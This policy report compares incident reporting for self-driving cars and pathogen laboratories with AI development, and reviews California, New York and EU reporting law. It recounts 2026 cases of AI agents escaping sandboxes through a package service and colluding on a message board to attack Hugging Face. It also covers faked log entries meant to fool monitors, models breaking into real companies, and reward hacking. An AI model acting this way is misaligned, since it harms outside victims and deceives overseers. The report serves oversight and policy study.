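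Comparisons with human drivers have a similar flaw, because people rarely report minor crashes to the authorities. Serious injuries are a better basis for comparison because they are harder to overlook. Waymo says its cars had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in 67 million miles in Los Angeles, where it would have expected human drivers to have 11 serious-injury crashes. If that benchmark is right, average drivers would have had about a 1 in 60,000 chance of covering the same distance without a serious-injury crash. Even if the benchmark is double the true rate, the chance is only about 1 in 245. The evidence is strong if the company's benchmark and count are accurate, but it applies only to the roads and weather in which Waymo operates.

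NHTSA declined in May 2026 to collect mileage from every company. It explained that the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to serve as a scorecard, and that investigators can ask for mileage when they need it. This is reasonable for an agency that can demand more information, but a researcher who downloads the file cannot do so.

### Duplicate and missing reports

Before the 2025 amendment, one crash could produce several reports. Ten crashes would produce ten reports if one company built and operated the vehicles, but twenty if one company supplied the software and another operated the vehicles, because both would report each crash. NHTSA found that these duplicates had little investigative value and sometimes caused confusion.

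Updates also add to the total. NHTSA expects 9,574 filings a year, including 445 updates to earlier reports. It gives each crash an identifier so that users can match filings, but its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the match can fail if a company omits the vehicle number or enters it wrongly. Some companies also confused ADS with Level 2 systems on earlier forms, which put crashes in the wrong category.

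Missing reports are a bigger problem, because a company must report a crash only if it learns of it. Some cars transmit crash data to the manufacturer almost at once. Others send little or nothing, so the manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless a customer calls. The company that monitors its cars best can therefore look the most dangerous. By late 2024, Tesla had reported more than 1,500 crashes, including 40 of the 45 fatal ones in NHTSA's data. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, pointed out that Tesla had more cars with driver assistance on the road than other companies and collected more real-time crash data.

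Ford, by contrast, learned of a fatal BlueCruise crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of another in Philadelphia when federal investigators called after a month. Consumer Reports notes that Ford was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed that collection to transmit crash data. Consumer Reports proposed that any company technically able to monitor its vehicles should be required to find and report crashes. NHTSA kept the existing definition of notice, which covers information from any source but does not require companies to look for crashes.

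### Disengagement reports in California

California also tried to measure how test vehicles behave when they do not crash. For about a decade, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies with testing permits to report disengagements each year. A disengagement occurs when the automated system fails and hands over control, or when the human test driver takes over for safety. Companies also reported their test miles, so journalists could rank them by miles per disengagement.

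The ranking was unreliable because companies had to judge which takeovers had been necessary for safety. If a test driver grabbed the wheel when a cyclist wobbled, one company might report it at once, while another might replay the event in simulation, conclude that the car would have avoided the cyclist, and leave it out. Test routes also differed, and a driver has far fewer reasons to intervene on a quiet suburban road than in central San Francisco.

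Publishing the figures created a bad incentive because each takeover made the company look worse, even though a cautious driver who takes over early is doing the job properly. A company could improve its number by choosing easier roads, defining a necessary takeover more narrowly, or encouraging its drivers to wait longer before intervening. Waiting longer would make testing more dangerous.

The California DMV notes that the reports also excluded simulation testing and any operation under a deployment permit. A company's service could therefore disappear from the reports when it began carrying the public.

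California's DMV proposed replacing disengagement reports with other measures, and adopted new rules on April 28, 2026. Companies must now report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* adds that the rules widen collision reporting and require data on miles travelled. The DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size, area, speed or operating weather when safety requires it. Robotaxi companies must still meet the California Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026).

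Hard braking is a better measure in one respect, because a sensor can record it without anyone deciding whether the car would have been safe. A company could still game it by tuning its cars to brake more gently, even when they should brake hard. Collecting collision reports too should help, since a car that brakes too late will tend to hit more things.

### What Cruise left out

The most serious known failure of crash reporting under the order involved a company that did file a report. On the night of October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

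Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. The company's report to NHTSA described the collision but omitted the dragging. In meetings with officials that day, Cruise tried to play a video of the event and did not explain what happened after the first stop. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later found that a poor internet connection had interfered with the video, and that executives had been preoccupied with correcting press reports that blamed their car for the original collision.

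The DMV said that it had seen footage only up to the first stop, and that it learned of the second movement from another government agency. Cruise disputed this and said it had shown the full video. On October 24, the DMV suspended the company's permits to run cars without a driver. The financial penalties came later:

- $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission
- $1.5 million to NHTSA, in a settlement of September 2024 that also imposed additional reporting duties
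- $500,000 as a criminal fine, in an agreement of November 2024 with federal prosecutors in which Cruise admitted to filing a false report

General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024. These fines were small for a company spending billions of dollars, and losing its permits did far more damage.

Cruise already knew about the dragging when it filed, so more time might not have fixed the report. The design of the form may have mattered more. A free-text narrative lets a company leave out an embarrassing detail without stating anything false. A direct question, such as whether the vehicle moved again after the impact, would have forced Cruise to disclose the dragging or give a false answer.

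The omission also came to light because there were other sources. The victim survived, emergency crews had to free her, and several agencies compared what they had seen.

### Releases from pathogen laboratories

Accidents in biological laboratories rarely have outside witnesses. The US Federal Select Agent Program regulates work with a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, called "select agents", that includes the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the program. Laboratories must register before they can hold anything on the list and must submit to inspections.

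A registered laboratory must notify the program immediately when it discovers a theft, loss or release, and send a fuller written report within seven days. A release includes any escape past the primary barrier, such as a sealed safety cabinet, and any event that exposes a worker. If a researcher drops a flask outside the cabinet, the laboratory must report it even if the spill stays in the room and nobody falls ill. It must also report a lost vial, even if somebody finds it in the wrong freezer the next day.

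Most reports therefore describe events that did little or no harm. In a 2012 review of the CDC's records, Henkel, Miller and Weyant counted 727 reports between 2004 and 2010, of which 639 were releases and 88 were losses. They identified 11 infections among laboratory workers and no deaths. USA Today later counted more than 1,100 reported incidents between 2008 and 2012. These totals have the same weakness as crash counts, because nobody publishes the number of experiments or hours of work behind them. A laboratory may have many reports because its practices are poor or because it trains its staff to report every spill.

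The program publishes annual summaries that give totals and types of event without naming laboratories. A 2002 federal law restricts disclosure of information that would identify who holds which agents, since terrorists could use it. The restriction protects laboratories from theft but also from public criticism, and people cannot learn whether a nearby laboratory has a bad safety record.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2017 that the program was not structurally separate from all of the laboratories it oversees, since both of its parent agencies run laboratories. It also found that inspections might not target the activities with the highest risk. The program's reporting duty does not cover laboratories that work only with unlisted pathogens, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis.

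Even a strict duty to report accidents fails when nobody notices them. In 2015, a private laboratory found live anthrax in a sample from the US Army's Dugway Proving Ground that should have contained only dead spores. The Army had been sending out such samples for years. It had not reported them as releases because its staff believed their method of killing the spores worked.

### What carries over to AI research

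The first lesson is to use triggers that leave little room for judgment. An inflated airbag is a better trigger than a driver's need to take over, because a company can't dispute whether the airbag inflated. For an AI agent, an equivalent might be a connection to any machine outside an approved list. A rule requiring developers to report "dangerous" behavior would repeat the problem with disengagement reports, because the most careful developer would probably report the most.

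Both schemes also show how to set a reporting threshold for unreleased systems. NHTSA's criterion is whether a vehicle was on a public road, regardless of whether it was for sale. A similar rule for AI would require a developer to report an unreleased model that reached somebody else's computer. The pathogen rules go further, because they count an escape past the first barrier even when the outer barriers hold. An AI version would cover an agent that broke out of its sandbox but stayed inside the company's network, which the AI Incident Database would probably exclude.

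NHTSA takes an early report and then requires updates, which partly addresses the Frontier Model Forum's concern about hasty reports. An incomplete first report does little harm if readers know it is provisional and the company must correct it. The order is a weaker model for near misses, which NHTSA refused to collect in 2026 because of the burden. Aviation collects many of its near-miss reports through a separate confidential channel.

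Independent checking of reports would be much harder to copy for AI training. NHTSA compares companies' reports with police records, press coverage and complaints from the public. The pathogen program has few outside witnesses, but its officials know which laboratories hold the agents and can inspect those laboratories. An authority that received reports about AI training would need a substitute, such as a right to examine logs, or it would learn only what developers noticed and chose to include.

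AI research also has no obvious equivalent of the mile. Suppose one developer has two sandbox escapes in a million three-minute agent runs, and another has one escape in a thousand week-long runs. The second developer's rate per run is 500 times higher, but the first has more escapes per million hours, at 40 compared with about six. Neither rate accounts for what the agents could access, and an agent without internet access has fewer ways to cause harm however long it runs. A fair comparison would need the number of runs, their length and the access each agent had.

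## What has gone wrong during AI training and testing, and how did it come to light?

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is probably the best-documented accident in AI testing, because the victim, the developer and outside researchers have each published an account of it. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within about two days. OpenAI took nine days to connect it with its own agents, although some of its staff had seen early signs of the same behaviour in May.

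### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can attack software. Each agent receives a program with a known weakness and must exploit that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work, because the filters would have hidden what the models could do. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages.

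According to OpenAI's August 26 technical report, agents got onto the internet through a flaw in this service on July 8. Two days later, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others. Between July 11 and July 13, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (the processes that handle datasets), downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for several internal systems. Most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use with more safeguards.

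Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company's monitoring system uses language models to separate serious alerts from routine ones, and a combination of signals exposed the intrusion. When the disclosure was published, the company knew that an autonomous agent was responsible, but not which model powered it.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own research servers, but nobody yet connected this with Hugging Face. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in and had found the address of OpenAI's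 package service during its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI learned that it was responsible. OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

Hugging Face had an address that OpenAI would have recognised, and only OpenAI could look up which agents had used it. If the two companies had shared this information through a common channel, they might have linked the address to the agents several days earlier.

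In its July announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the activity on OpenAI's own servers, but the August report shows that linking it to Hugging Face depended on what the victim already knew. Someone who read only the July announcement would probably give OpenAI's monitoring too much credit.

### The warnings before the attack

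Agents had been misusing the package service for months. On May 12, an agent in training could not find a file its task required, so it left a note in the service asking other agents to upload the file. More agents found such notes and added their own. By May 26, agents had used the service to reach the internet, and around that date an internal team noticed the notes and some of the forbidden internet access.

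On June 27, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages in the same way. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the service and took it down. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it, blocked the weaknesses they had found and told the vendor. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents had internet access again the next day.

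Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". The company concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not realise in early July that the message board existed or why it mattered, although one team had seen it in May and responders had identified it in June.

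Even a simple internal list of incidents might have helped. Suppose staff had recorded the May sighting and the June alert under the name of the package service. A responder who looked up that name on July 5 would have found two earlier cases of agents using it to communicate, and might have kept the evaluations off for longer. This is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI's report gives no count of similar alerts that turned out to be harmless, so it is hard to judge how much these two would have stood out.

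### What the logs preserved

Hugging Face had AI agents sort through more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and says the work took hours instead of the usual days.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. Investigators reconstructed these actions by matching Hugging Face's logs with logs from an outside sandbox that the agents had used. The logs showed what the agents did, but only OpenAI had their instructions and reasoning.

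OpenAI gave some of that material to outside researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on a copy of the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript contains one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a task.

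The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Many had been told to exploit a weakness that nobody could exploit, so they looked for a way to fool the automated scorer. The chains of thought of the agents that joined the attack show that they recognised it as outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the other agents.

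OpenAI's figures support the idea that impossible tasks caused much of this. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The accounts differ on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI's July announcement described an attempt to obtain the test solutions, and its August report also describes agents looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. As far as the researchers know, OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

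This disagreement affects how other developers might respond. If the agents were trying to get answers, a developer might hide the answer key more carefully. But that would have done little good if METR's account is right, and it would be better to start by removing the impossible tasks. A record based only on the July announcement would point readers towards hiding the answer key, which is the weaker remedy.

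### What METR could not examine

The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. Under the terms that OpenAI set, they could study events from June 26 to July 13 and answer seven agreed questions. This left out:

- the warnings in May
- the later intrusion into OpenAI's own servers
- how well the safeguards and the company's response had worked
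- how training had produced the behaviour

The researchers also could not run the main research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the researchers' report, though the researchers say that, apart from the redactions they noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before it was published, so their work is not an independent check of that report's claims.

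METR itself favours a wider inquiry. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the planned fixes would work, which it acknowledges could take weeks or months. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the investigation's narrow terms and asked for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have.

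The transcripts were also imperfect evidence. In at least 96 of them, about 7%, agents had faked entries so that the log showed one command while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of this kind, but could not rule out subtler fakes. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that no manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different record from the transcripts it gave to METR, but neither report explains whether they do.

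The researchers also had far too much text to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face. It made mistakes, such as failing to make clear in a summary that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The researchers saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol was lying to them, but doubted that they would have noticed if it had been.

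Longer access improved the report. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, and for the first two visits it supplied about 285 transcripts that matched signs of the intrusion. For the third, it added 1,196 transcripts, partly overlapping with the first set, from agents that had used the message board for any purpose. The researchers substantially revised their account after each return visit. The counts of agents and messages are now fairly reliable because they come from nearly complete raw records, but the descriptions of motive are less certain because they depend more on the AI analyst's choice of examples.

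### Anthropic's search of its old tests

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own cyber evaluations for agents that had reached the internet. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents by the next day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest dated from April. The misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, Irregular, had left tests that were supposed to be offline connected to the internet, which caused the incidents.

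All three incidents involved searches for a flag in a fictional company's systems, and the models responded differently when they met real ones:

- Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In four separate runs, it recognised that the company was real but carried on, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.
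- An internal research model compromised a company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic suggests that newer models may respond more appropriately, but cautions that these were not controlled comparisons. The evidence for a trend is very weak because there was only one incident per model, each in a different scenario. The incidents much more strongly support checking the internet connection, since every model that went wrong had been falsely told it was offline.

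The logs had been available for months, and Anthropic searched them only because another company had published a report of its own failure. An incident report can thus help an organisation that had no part in the original event find its own incidents. Anthropic could not have relied on the victims to detect the intrusions. By July 30 it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

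Even this search missed a case. On September 9, Anthropic disclosed a fourth intrusion, from January, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout*. News reports differ on why the company missed it. Infosecurity Magazine attributes the miss to the AI agents that searched the transcripts, while a news story on the website of the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd refers to a set of test sessions that Anthropic had overlooked in the first review. A better search tool would fix the first problem, but fixing the second requires a complete inventory of past tests. Anthropic later widened its search to 481 million transcripts and reported no further cases.

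METR is now investigating all four incidents. SecurityWeek reports that METR will have an initial eight weeks and wide access to transcripts and staff, so it may answer questions that it had no time or permission to pursue at OpenAI.

### How long the delays were

The table gives the main dates, all in 2026. Where an account gives only a month, the delay is a range or a minimum.

| Incident | Event | Detection | Affected party told | Publication | Delay from event to detection |
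|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents took over the company's package service | June 26 | July 5, by OpenAI | Not applicable | August | 9 days |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | By July 13, by Hugging Face; July 20, by OpenAI | July 20 | July 16, by Hugging Face; July 21, by OpenAI | About 2 days for Hugging Face, 9 for OpenAI |
| Claude models broke into three organisations | April to July | July 24, by Anthropic | July 27, for the two it could reach | July 30 | 85 to 114 days for the earliest |
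| A Claude model broke into a fourth organisation | January | August or early September, by Anthropic | By September 9 | September 9 | At least 182 days |

Anthropic's false police tip of July 18, with its 72-day delay, came to light on September 28.

In the first three Anthropic cases, the company took far longer to detect the incidents than to report them. It contacted the affected organisations three days after finding the incidents and published its account three days later. A five-day reporting deadline counted from discovery would have changed almost nothing, because the April intrusion had by then gone unnoticed for about three months. US crash reporting rules have the same weakness.

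Members of Congress raised this delay in a follow-up letter to Anthropic, published by the Office of Rep. Casar. They complained that the company had not provided information they had asked for, and wanted a report comparable in depth to OpenAI's, with a complete timeline. Anthropic's July post gives exact dates for the investigation but only the month of the earliest intrusion, so outsiders cannot work out the delay for each victim.

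OpenAI staff noticed agents' forbidden internet access around May 26, the day the agents gained it, so a table could list the detection delay as zero. But the attack on Hugging Face began 46 days later. For that incident, the time from first sighting to effective action is more informative than the time to detection.

### Mistakes that harmed no outsider

Some training errors affect only the model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes one from 2019, when Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI were training GPT-2, an early language model, to write text that people rated highly. A code change accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so text that people would rate lowest received the highest reward. The part of the score that kept the writing natural still worked, so the output remained fluent. Raters had instructions to give very low scores to sexually explicit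 text, so the model learned to write it. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

The error harmed nobody outside the laboratory, and correcting the sign fixed it. The case is still useful to other developers because the model never produced incoherent text, the usual symptom of a broken reward.

In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally left out a training dataset meant to teach the model to refuse harmful instructions from the businesses that deploy it. Early versions of the model had been too willing to follow such instructions. A checklist of datasets might have prevented this clerical mistake.

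OpenAI found several training errors while investigating the Hugging Face attack. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original and copied it, and the automated grader rewarded the copy as correct. In another, the agent had to set a particular time on a social media post, but the page had no control for that. The agent took over the underlying machine to change the time, and earned a reward for that too.

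These rewards probably made the later incident more likely. OpenAI reviewed old chains of thought and found that agents' out-of-bounds probing of their surroundings increased over part of one training run that fed into the research model. Severe cases of unauthorised communication also rose sharply. The evidence is only a correlation in OpenAI's own data, which METR's terms did not allow it to check. But a causal link is plausible, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, including behaviour nobody intended.

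If a database accepted only events with an outside victim, its record of this case would start in July. It would omit the impossible tasks and mistaken rewards from earlier in the year, even though another developer could have checked its own training for both.

### Why the accounts are hard to search and compare

The records of the Hugging Face attack are in many places. Hugging Face published a statement and later a technical timeline. OpenAI published an announcement in July, which it later updated, and gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August. It then released a technical report and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The technical report has 37 pages and the METR and Redwood analysis has 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Willison had to build his timeline from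 a video of the talk.

These accounts use different names for the same things, so a search for any one name would miss some of them, and someone who found them all would still have to match the names. OpenAI first called the main model "pre-release", then clarified a week later that it was an internal prototype never intended for release. METR calls it "HPIM" in its report, short for highly persistent internal model. OpenAI also withheld the name of one affected service, calling it "Organization 1" in its technical report.

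Important details can be hard to find even within one report. A developer might want to know whether other companies' agents had improvised message boards, as OpenAI's had. Wijk and colleagues mention only in a footnote that this had happened, with a link to an incident report from the UK's AI Security Institute. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would have no reason to know that the problem was more widespread.

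The two companies' figures are also hard to compare, because they measure different activities. Anthropic's July review found that 6 of its 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, had led to a break-in. At OpenAI, about 700 agents joined the attack, out of what METR describes as tens of thousands in the ExploitGym experiments. OpenAI's rate was clearly higher, but Anthropic counted every run in which the model could have reached the internet, across many tests over a long period. OpenAI's figure comes from a few days of one test, in which agents recruited one another, so their decisions were not independent.

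A single company may use two standards of severity. In a July post, Anthropic described the Opus 4.7 break-in as having the most serious impact. By September, according to SecurityWeek, the company was most concerned about the Mythos 5 incident, because of the lengths the model had gone to. These judgments are compatible, since the first is about damage to the victim and the second is about what the model might do in future. A database with only one field for severity would force its editor to choose between them.

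The AI Incident Database is probably the closest thing to a public list of laboratory incidents, and it makes scattered accounts easier to find by collecting them in one place. But the reversed reward and the copied library would probably not qualify for inclusion, since neither error left the laboratory.

The OECD's monitor records the Anthropic intrusions in two entries, much as it split the Hugging Face attack. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), dated July 30, covers the three intrusions that Anthropic announced that day. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dated September 1, covers what appear to be the same three intrusions, and its only news is that Anthropic had tightened its security in response.

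## Which laws require developers to report incidents before release?

California, New York and the European Union have laws that can require a developer to report an incident involving a model it has not released, though New York's takes effect only in January 2027. The two state laws apply to unreleased models but, with one exception, require a report only when an incident involves death, injury or enormous damage. The EU's rules cover less severe harm but exempt much of the research that comes before release. The United States has no general federal duty to report such incidents. Two bills are before Congress, and in October 2026 the White House demanded that developers disclose incidents immediately, but neither the bills nor the demand is binding.

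### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, these developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

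- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

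A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

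These conditions exclude some events that most people would expect a safety law to cover. For example, if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of an unreleased model and nobody was hurt, the theft would not be an incident of the first kind, even if the developer feared it would lead to harm later.

Only the fourth kind requires no actual harm, and only it has an exception for evaluations. The deception must take place outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". If testers build a scenario to find out whether a model will secretly disable its monitor, and it does, the developer does not have to report it. If the same model disabled its monitor while writing code for the developer's staff, the exception would not apply, and the developer would have to decide whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. If a model caused somebody's death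 during an evaluation, the developer would have to report it whatever the evaluation was for.

The definition is not limited to released models, and the state's reporting form must include a question about whether an incident was associated with internal use. It is less clear whether the definition covers incidents during training. The law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a developer might argue that a model halfway through its first training run does not yet qualify. But the definition of a frontier developer includes companies that have only begun training, which suggests that the legislature did not intend the law to apply only after training finishes.

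A developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. A developer that learns more may amend its report but does not have to, whereas NHTSA requires car companies to correct theirs.

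The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public will not see them. From 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Because the law covers so few companies, the state may struggle to describe an incident usefully without revealing which company was involved.

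The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. It applies only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine if they don't. NHTSA can seek far larger sums from car companies for a series of violations.

Members of the public can also file reports through the portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. In principle, this lets the victim of an escaped agent report it if the developer doesn't. However, Cal OES is only required to review reports from developers.

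### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Its text uses the same four kinds of incident as California's law, with the same exception for evaluations (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). An event that falls below California's threshold should therefore fall below New York's too, unless the two states interpret the words differently.

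The main change is that a developer must report sooner, within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition makes it harder for a developer to delay its report by prolonging its investigation.

Reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which can share them with other government bodies. The reports are exempt from public disclosure, but the office will publish its first annual summary in 2028. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. They must also register with the office and share the cost of running it. This funding at least partly addresses the Frontier Model Forum's complaint that reporting duties come without staff to act on the reports.

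The law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI, so a university laboratory doing such research would not have to report an accident that a company would. Few universities, however, could afford to train a model this large.

### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", which it defines as incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The list is close to the OECD's, but for most kinds of harm the threshold is higher. The Act sets no minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage.

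Companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones, must record serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The voluntary Code of Practice turns "without undue delay" into deadlines for the companies that sign it, including OpenAI. A signatory's first report is due:

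- within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the copying of model weights
- within ten days for a death
- within 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

The deadline starts when the company learns that its model was involved. A company that has not signed the Code still has the duty under the Act, but must show that it complies in another way. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

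The Act's research exemptions could leave many events before release outside its reporting rules. The Act excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service, as well as models built solely for scientific research. The first exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. That phrase fits a planned trial, such as letting a new system sort real job applications, but it fits an accident less well, because nobody plans a real-world test when an agent escapes from a sandbox.

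| | California | New York, from 2027 | EU, most capable general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four kinds | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Two to 15 days under the Code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
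| Publicity | Confidential, with an annual summary from 2027 | Confidential, with an annual summary from 2028 | No duty to publish reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Training and evaluation | Covered, except deception in tests designed to elicit it | As in California | Largely exempt before the model reaches the market |
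| Internal use | Covered | Covered | Depends on whether the exemption applies |

### The Hugging Face breach under each law

On August 10, 2026, a deputy director of Cal OES told a legislative hearing that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He did not go through the definition clause by clause in the remarks it quotes, but only one clause is in doubt. The first and third kinds of incident require death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The second requires a catastrophe, and no account of the attack suggests damage near $1 billion.

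The fourth kind of incident is harder to rule out. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* (2026) reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the actual exception is narrower. It covers evaluations designed to find out whether a model would deceive its developer, while OpenAI was testing whether agents could exploit weaknesses in the programs it gave them. If the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring, the exception would not obviously apply.

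Sixteen days after the hearing, METR and Redwood's researchers published some evidence of such deception. They found that agents had faked log entries in at least 96 transcripts. Even with this evidence, the state would have needed to conclude that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that it didn't, because the fakes the researchers found were small and obvious. Others could reply that hundreds of agents secretly cooperating in a cyberattack is about as clear a warning of catastrophe as anyone should expect. The phrase "materially increased" gives no measure for settling this disagreement.

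In the EU, OpenAI did notify the authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). GovAI's summary does not identify the provision OpenAI relied on. The best candidate is the Code's "serious cybersecurity breach", which describes the attack well and requires no injury. If that provision applied, OpenAI had five days to report from July 20, when it learned that its agents were responsible.

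The research exemption probably did not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, because customers could already use it. If OpenAI's unreleased research model had acted alone, the company would have had a better argument that the exemption applied. OpenAI's notification does not prove that it was required to report the incident, because a company may notify a regulator as a precaution or to stay on good terms.

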